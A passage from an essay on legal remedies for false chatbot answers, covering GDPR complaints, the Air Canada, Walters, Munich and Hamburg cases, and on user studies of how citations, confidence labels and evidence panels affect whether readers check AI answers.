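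On paper, this fits Schrems's date of birth, but the complaint that noyb filed about it in Austria in April 2024 has had no outcome. The Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement, then decided that the case wasn't Austria's alone. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a complaints unit at the Irish regulator has had the complaint since January 2025. In late October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still listed the complaint as pending. The complaint about Holmen, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, has also moved to Ireland and was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb.

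If the Irish regulator finds against OpenAI, it will have to decide whether the company must correct the model itself or only what users see. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen is already correct when it searches the web. But noyb argues that the GDPR covers what a company processes internally as well as what it shows to users, and wants OpenAI to fine-tune the model. Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they don't, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that it depends on the model.

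In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A user who requests a comic story about a neighbor knows that it is made up. Holmen asked a factual question and got an answer with true details in it, so the case for treating that answer as personal data looks much stronger.

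### Why the right to contest a decision rarely helps

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually contest the result and demand that a human step in.

Most chat answers aren't decisions about anyone. An assistant that tells a buyer "You are too late" gives information, and the buyer can still write to the shop. Even if the shop's program rejected the return automatically, losing the price of a coat would probably not be significant enough to count. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that logic, a chatbot's assessment of a job applicant might count if the employer nearly always followed it.

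Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit, even if the decisions aren't fully automatic. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but the article doesn't give people a right to a different decision. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on.

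### When a company has to stand by its chatbot

Courts have acted faster than regulators. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandparent died. Air Canada's chatbot suggested Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Staff later said the airline didn't allow this.

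The chatbot's answer cited a page that contradicted it, through a link on the words "bereavement fares", as the Canadian law firm Lerners notes. Moffatt hadn't opened the page. The tribunal still ruled against the airline, finding that a customer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another, as Business Law Today reports. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages because Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

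Air Canada had also argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission".

On 12 May 2026, an appeal court in Hamm, Germany, held an aesthetic medicine practice responsible for its chatbot's false claim that the practice's two doctors were specialists in fields such as plastic surgery. The court added that the practice would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the judgment wasn't final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

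These two cases apply well to the coat example, since a shop that puts an assistant on its website is in the same position as the airline or the practice. Moffatt won money, but the award alone changed nothing for the next passenger. The German order helps later customers because it forbids the practice from repeating the claims.

### Warnings about errors

People defamed by a chatbot usually have no contract with its developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it wrongly stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

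The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and there were signs in the conversation that ChatGPT couldn't open the document. It also found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users that some remained. Walters had also suffered no loss, since the journalist soon found out that the claim was false and never published it.

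A general disclaimer doesn't identify which claim to doubt, so it seems odd that it protects a company this well. The result is easier to accept in this case because the only known reader was a journalist who checked the answer.

Another American case may test the point. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his defamation suit against Google, whose earlier chatbot, Bard, had falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation rules at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later. One is whether Google deliberately biased the model against Starbuck. He bases this claim on what the chatbot wrote, and the judge wouldn't dismiss it before seeing evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that models predict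 their own behavior no better than an outsider does, which suggests treating such statements with great caution.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided the case most directly relevant to correcting an answer for everyone. In January, people who searched Google for a publishing house together with the word "scam" got an AI Overview that began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious practices. The overview also associated the publisher with companies it had no connection to and claimed that it lured customers into subscriptions. None of the pages linked in the overview connected the publisher to those companies.

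The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February. Google asked for more information on 24 February. At some point its system began to produce a different text, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, and that informed users would know to check the links. The court rejected both arguments. The overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, so it was Google's own statement. Whoever makes a statement is generally responsible for it, even if readers could refute it by further research. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article.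 They also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The ruling also closes a gap in legal remedies. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the claim. As a company, it couldn't use the GDPR either, and the judges found that the AI Act only let it complain to a regulator. If Google had been answerable only for obvious violations, as an ordinary search engine is, there might have been nobody who had to correct a false claim that took some work to disprove.

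The false text had already disappeared, but the court still issued an injunction because Google hadn't given a binding promise and its algorithms might produce the claims again. Each repetition can now cost Google up to €250,000. The court let Google choose how to prevent repetitions, whether by a filter, a change to the search or a better model.

The publisher won only in part. It couldn't stop the claim that it worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publisher hadn't shown that it was false.

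Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The ruling may not last, since Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management. The ruling is consistent with an earlier German order, described in Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false statement about an association's funding, which its chatbot Grok had posted publicly on X.

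The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Walters sought damages, for which the Georgia court required fault, while a German injunction against future statements doesn't require fault. The facts also differed, because Google showed its overview to anyone who typed the search, and nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act. This can be consistent with the Munich court's decision to refuse Google a host's protection, because that protection covers only what users supply. OpenAI could be protected as a host for its users' prompts and custom chatbots and still be responsible for ChatGPT's answers. Lorente and Gardhouse mainly want the classification because it would oblige OpenAI to assess and reduce risks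 to the public, whether or not anyone sues.

### A duty to tell the truth?

All these cases need a victim, but a slightly wrong account of when the 14 days start may mislead thousands of buyers, none of whom would go to court over it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call such output "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident output that contains small errors, misleading references or bias. They think it does more damage in the long run than obvious inventions, because it gradually degrades what people collectively know. EU law contains few duties to be truthful, and these mostly apply to particular professions or public bodies. The paper therefore proposes a new duty for providers to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, and draw on more varied and representative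 sources.

One objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. A regulator that could fine a company for false answers about a return period could also fine it for answers about a disputed war or a minister's record. American courts are especially wary of giving the government this power. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to hold military medals, even though the defendant had plainly lied.

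The Munich judges treated some of the overview's sentences as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but gave them less weight because they came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, and because Google offered the feature mainly as a business. (Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free speech protection, since the judges refused one of the publisher's requests on free speech grounds.) The judges' reasoning is only a partial reply, because people also have an interest in receiving information, and a company that fears fines could stop answering questions about controversial subjects.

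The technical objection is that nobody can build a model that is always right. Wachter and colleagues accept this, writing that removing every error before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against, and that most technical fixes can only partly reduce careless speech. The objection is a strong argument against punishing every false answer, but a weaker one against requiring reasonable care, which is all the law requires of doctors and airlines.

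The law could give providers a narrower duty to check that cited pages support an answer, accept corrections from outsiders, and apply the good ones for every user. A regulator could enforce this duty without deciding what is true in most disputes, because it would check what the page states and how the company handled a complaint. The Munich court thought that Google could compare its overviews with their sources, although the programs that make such comparisons are still often wrong.

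This duty would have caught the error in the publisher's case, where no linked page supported the claim, and in Moffatt's, where the linked page contradicted it. It wouldn't have protected Holmen from the first false answer, because ChatGPT cited nothing that anyone could check. For serious accusations against a named person, the duty would also have to forbid answers without a source.

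## Designing answers that readers check

A provider can correct an error for everyone only after someone notices it. Readers could notice many errors themselves, since chatbots now often show their sources, but most readers do not check those sources.

### How often readers check

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems but did not mention the references to them. The students' rates of hovering the mouse over references and clicking on them were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often accepted answers without checking them, even from Qwen, whose references were the least accurate of the nine.

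Ouyang and Narechania call this study preliminary, and it probably makes the students look more careless than they were. One question was why leaves change color in the fall, and many of them would have known the answer. Students could also have read a source's name without interacting with it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a larger test in March 2024. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address on hover. People looked at an address for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. This is a light check, because an address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer.

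People describe themselves as more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, during the research. Only 39 of the 1,000 survey respondents said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did.

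These figures can all be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify "some of the time". The most common method in the survey was to look for more information online, which a record of mouse movements would not show. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, which is a weak check.

### Trust without scrutiny

Ding and colleagues also asked people to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some groups got citations taken at random from other people's questions, and the paper reports that even these raised trust.

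The numbers support this only weakly. In the main analysis, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The paper doesn't test that difference across all the answers. It is also hard to see how randomness lowered the average so much, since relevant and random citations looked identical to anyone who didn't hover over them. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the drop, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

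The study's design supports its main claim better than its results do. If seeing a citation number makes people trust an answer more, the effect should be just as strong when the cited page is irrelevant, as long as readers don't open it.

People who checked the citations gave lower trust ratings. They chose for themselves whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Those who discovered that a citation was random didn't rate the chatbot's next answers noticeably lower.

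*When Should I Trust This?* tested ways of showing confidence as well as sources. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. The screenshot showed confidence as a label, a percentage or a chat bubble, showed source icons with or without matching wording, or showed nothing extra. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

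The differences between these indicators were small. Before participants knew whether the answers were right, they trusted those with a plain label or source icons slightly more than those with a percentage. The confidence level shown was unrelated to whether an answer was right, but it affected perceived accuracy as much as correctness did. On a five-point scale, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers, respectively.

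Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a label, so this result isn't evidence against indicators. The more serious limitation is that participants saw static images and couldn't open a source, so the experiment measured their impressions rather than their checking.

The interviews show why a confidence percentage may not help. Some of the eight interviewees took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" will probably check less than one who sees a 15% chance of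 error, so even a perfectly calibrated number could mislead.

A source icon or a confidence label can make a wrong answer more believable without helping anyone find the mistake. A developer who measured trust or satisfaction would count the added icon or label as an improvement. A better test would measure how many wrong answers readers catch and how many right ones they reject.

### Putting the passage beside the claim

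Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, came close to measuring this. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation.

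| Shown beside the answer | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, so they are approximate. The contrast doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, with no statistically significant differences.

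The explanations were the fastest aid and by far the worst at exposing errors. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. A model told to find faults might do better. Still, a chatbot that gives reasons for its own answer does much the same as the model in this test, and its readers may mistake those reasons for a check.

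The paragraphs saved time but seem to have made people somewhat too suspicious. They were also less reliable for answers that drew on several parts of an article. For those answers, the full text gave the highest accuracy, although its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance. The same problem arises in the coat example, where a quotation from Article 9 proves the 14-day period, but a buyer who reads only that quotation won't discover that Article 16 excludes tailored coats. The answer should therefore quote the exception as well.

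A citation can also point to the exact sentence instead of the top of a document. In the coat example, the buyer then wouldn't have to search the whole directive. The interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* wanted this kind of link, and they preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts take less effort to check. Their answers are evidence of what people like. The times in Irons and colleagues' study suggest that links to exact sentences would also save effort, but the researchers didn't test such links.

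### Evidence that opens on request

Showing every passage would make a short answer hard to find, so an interface can hide the passages until the reader asks for them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people who saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the page showed whether an AI system rated it true or false and how certain the system was, and participants could click to open two documents on the same page. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

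In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people clicked them between 10% and 28% of the time.

Participants probably read the evidence partly because it was on the same page and partly because of the task. The researchers paid them to evaluate the AI, and half of its verdicts were wrong, so they had reason to check. A person asking about a coat has neither incentive. The study is good evidence that people will read sources when doing so is easy and matters to the task, but weaker evidence that a fold-out panel would change everyday habits.

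Explanations again reduced checking. Participants who saw only the verdict and its certainty were the most likely to open all the documents, at 83%, compared with 55% and 57% for those who saw one of two kinds of written explanation. But the explanations didn't lead people to follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. This may be because an explanation does less harm when the evidence is one click away, which would fit with Irons and colleagues' results.

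When researchers removed the names of the sources, people tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An excerpt should therefore come with its publisher's name. Otherwise, readers could mistake a marketing page full of percentages for the best evidence available.

### Flagging the weakest claim

Even at 33 seconds each, checking 20 claims takes 11 minutes, and the reader may still miss an error. Flagging the claim most likely to be wrong could save most of that time.

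Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that flagging uncertainty can also backfire. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with a score, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

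Shading words raised the share of answers that people agreed with from 67% to 73%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it clicked on links roughly 40% less often than people who saw no scores. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to have summarized everything important. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate.

The flags were part of the problem, because the shading showed how uncertain the model was about its next word, which depends on wording as well as facts. A model may give "parcel" and "package" similar probabilities but assign a high probability to a wrong deadline. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, since models' estimates are often overconfident in practice. The result is therefore a reason for caution about current flags, but it doesn't show what effect accurate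 ones would have.

A flag may also need to include advice on what to do. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, gives a reason for doubting each one and suggests a response. Eighteen people used both this tool and a version with plain confidence cues for a task in which they could do only a limited amount of checking. They checked more efficiently with the ranked list and found the work less demanding. With so few participants, this is at best a promising start.

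In earlier sessions with 12 other people, Mei and colleagues had found that readers struggle to locate doubtful passages by themselves. Readers distrusted very precise details, but also vague ones, and those who knew little about a subject tended to doubt everything equally. One reader did spot what looked like a contradiction, an object that people had observed in 1054 but "first detected" in 1968. (If the text was about the Crab Nebula, both dates could be right, because people saw the exploding star in 1054 and astronomers found the pulsar it left behind in 1968.)

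Flagging contradictions in an answer may work better than flagging hesitant words. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Software could look for inconsistencies and highlight them. If an answer gives the start of a 14-day period as the delivery date in one sentence and the order date in another, a buyer who sees both highlighted knows what to look up.

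### A full record behind a short answer

A reader who disputes an answer may need more than a passage or a flag. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard record for each claim that an AI system acts on. The name stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence. A record might look like this for the coat, with some of the fields left out:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The buyer has until 16 March to tell the shop. |
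| Claim type | Legal |
| Premises | A consumer bought the coat online, and it arrived on 2 March. |
| Warrant | The withdrawal period is 14 days from delivery. |
| Evidence | The courier's record; Article 9 |
| Defeaters | The shop made the coat to measure. The shop never mentioned the right to withdraw. |
| Missing | The shop's own terms |
| Status | Accepted with qualification |

The type of claim determines what evidence it needs. A legal claim needs a text that is in force, while a claim that longer return periods increase sales would need evidence that can separate cause from coincidence. The record also has fields for criticisms, the credibility of sources and a history of revisions. Nobody can overwrite an old record, so a correction has to appear as a new revision.

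Chang and Chang designed TRACE for systems of AI agents, not for people reading answers. Its main rule is that a system may not store a memory or approve a plan without a record. In their example, a program planning a flood rescue confidently predicts success, although its own scores show that the situation is unfamiliar. The record puts the plan on hold and includes a request for a drone inspection. The paper offers this only as an illustration and reports no performance results.

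Readers would find such records far too long. The entries in the table total 58 words for one claim. The original coat answer has at least five claims in 97 words, so its records would be about 300 words long and take just over a minute to read, even without the missing fields. They would also take time to produce. The paper's suggested procedure has eight stages. If each stage needed one model call per claim, the coat answer would take 40 calls, though the paper also allows a single call to write a whole record.

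The records may still be worth keeping, even if they are hidden by default. Most buyers would never open one, but a buyer whose shop refuses the return could see which premise to dispute, and staff could find every answer that relied on a rule that has changed. Someone would have to check the entries, because a model can list a source it didn't use under "Evidence", as it can in an ordinary citation. Chang and Chang accept that the model is unreliable and argue that a fixed form makes its output easier to check.

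### The coat answer in 58 words

The original coat answer was complete enough to check, but few people would want 97 words about returning a coat. With a limit of 60 words, it could become:

> You have 14 days from delivery to tell the shop you're withdrawing, then up to 14 more to send the coat back. This covers coats bought online from a business in the EU, but not ones made to your measurements. You may have longer if the shop's terms allow it or if the shop never told you about this right.

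A part earns its place if leaving it out could make a buyer do the wrong thing.

| Part | Words | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "from delivery" | 2 | The buyer counts from the order and gives up too early. |
| "to tell the shop you're withdrawing" | 6 | The buyer posts the coat without telling the shop. |
| "then up to 14 more to send the coat back" | 10 | The buyer thinks the coat has to be back within the first 14 days. |
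| "bought online from a business in the EU" | 8 | Someone who bought from a private seller relies on a right they don't have. |
| "but not ones made to your measurements" | 7 | A buyer returns a tailored coat and gets no refund. |
| The last sentence | 18 | A buyer who has missed the deadline doesn't look for a later one. |

The text no longer includes the article numbers. Instead, each rule can link to the sentence of the directive that supports it, shown with the name of the law and the date when someone last compared the answer with that sentence. A buyer whose shop has refused a return still needs the number in the text to paste into an email, and anyone who gets the answer by voice needs it there too.

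The warning that the answer will need changing if the EU amends the law is also gone, because it applies to every legal answer and gives the buyer nothing to act on. A date beside the quotation is more useful, since the buyer can see whether the quotation is a week or three years old.

With another ten words, the answer could mention that the shop's website must have a withdrawal function. That would help more buyers than the last clause, about shops that never mention the right. The clause deserves the space more only because it can give a buyer who needs it another year to withdraw.

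Nobody has tested this version, and it may be no better at getting people to check. A developer could find out by changing "14 days" to "30 days" in some copies and counting how many buyers notice.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules deal mostly with how a model should behave, and only indirectly with whether anyone checks it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behavior. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

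In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has and to admit when it doesn't know something. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

An assistant could follow all of this and still give the coat's buyer an answer that is hard to check. An honest assistant won't invent an article number, but it still has to decide whether to put the real one in the text, put it behind a link or leave it out. Calibration doesn't determine which of six claims to flag, and respect for the buyer's judgment doesn't determine what evidence should be enough to change the answer or whether the next buyer gets the corrected version.

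Letting the model decide some of the format of its answers is sensible, since a lawyer and a person carrying a parcel need different answers to the same question. But a model's judgment can't fix an interface that opens every source in a new window, and a general commitment to honesty is hard for outsiders to measure. A developer could leave the format open and still publish how many planted errors its users catch.
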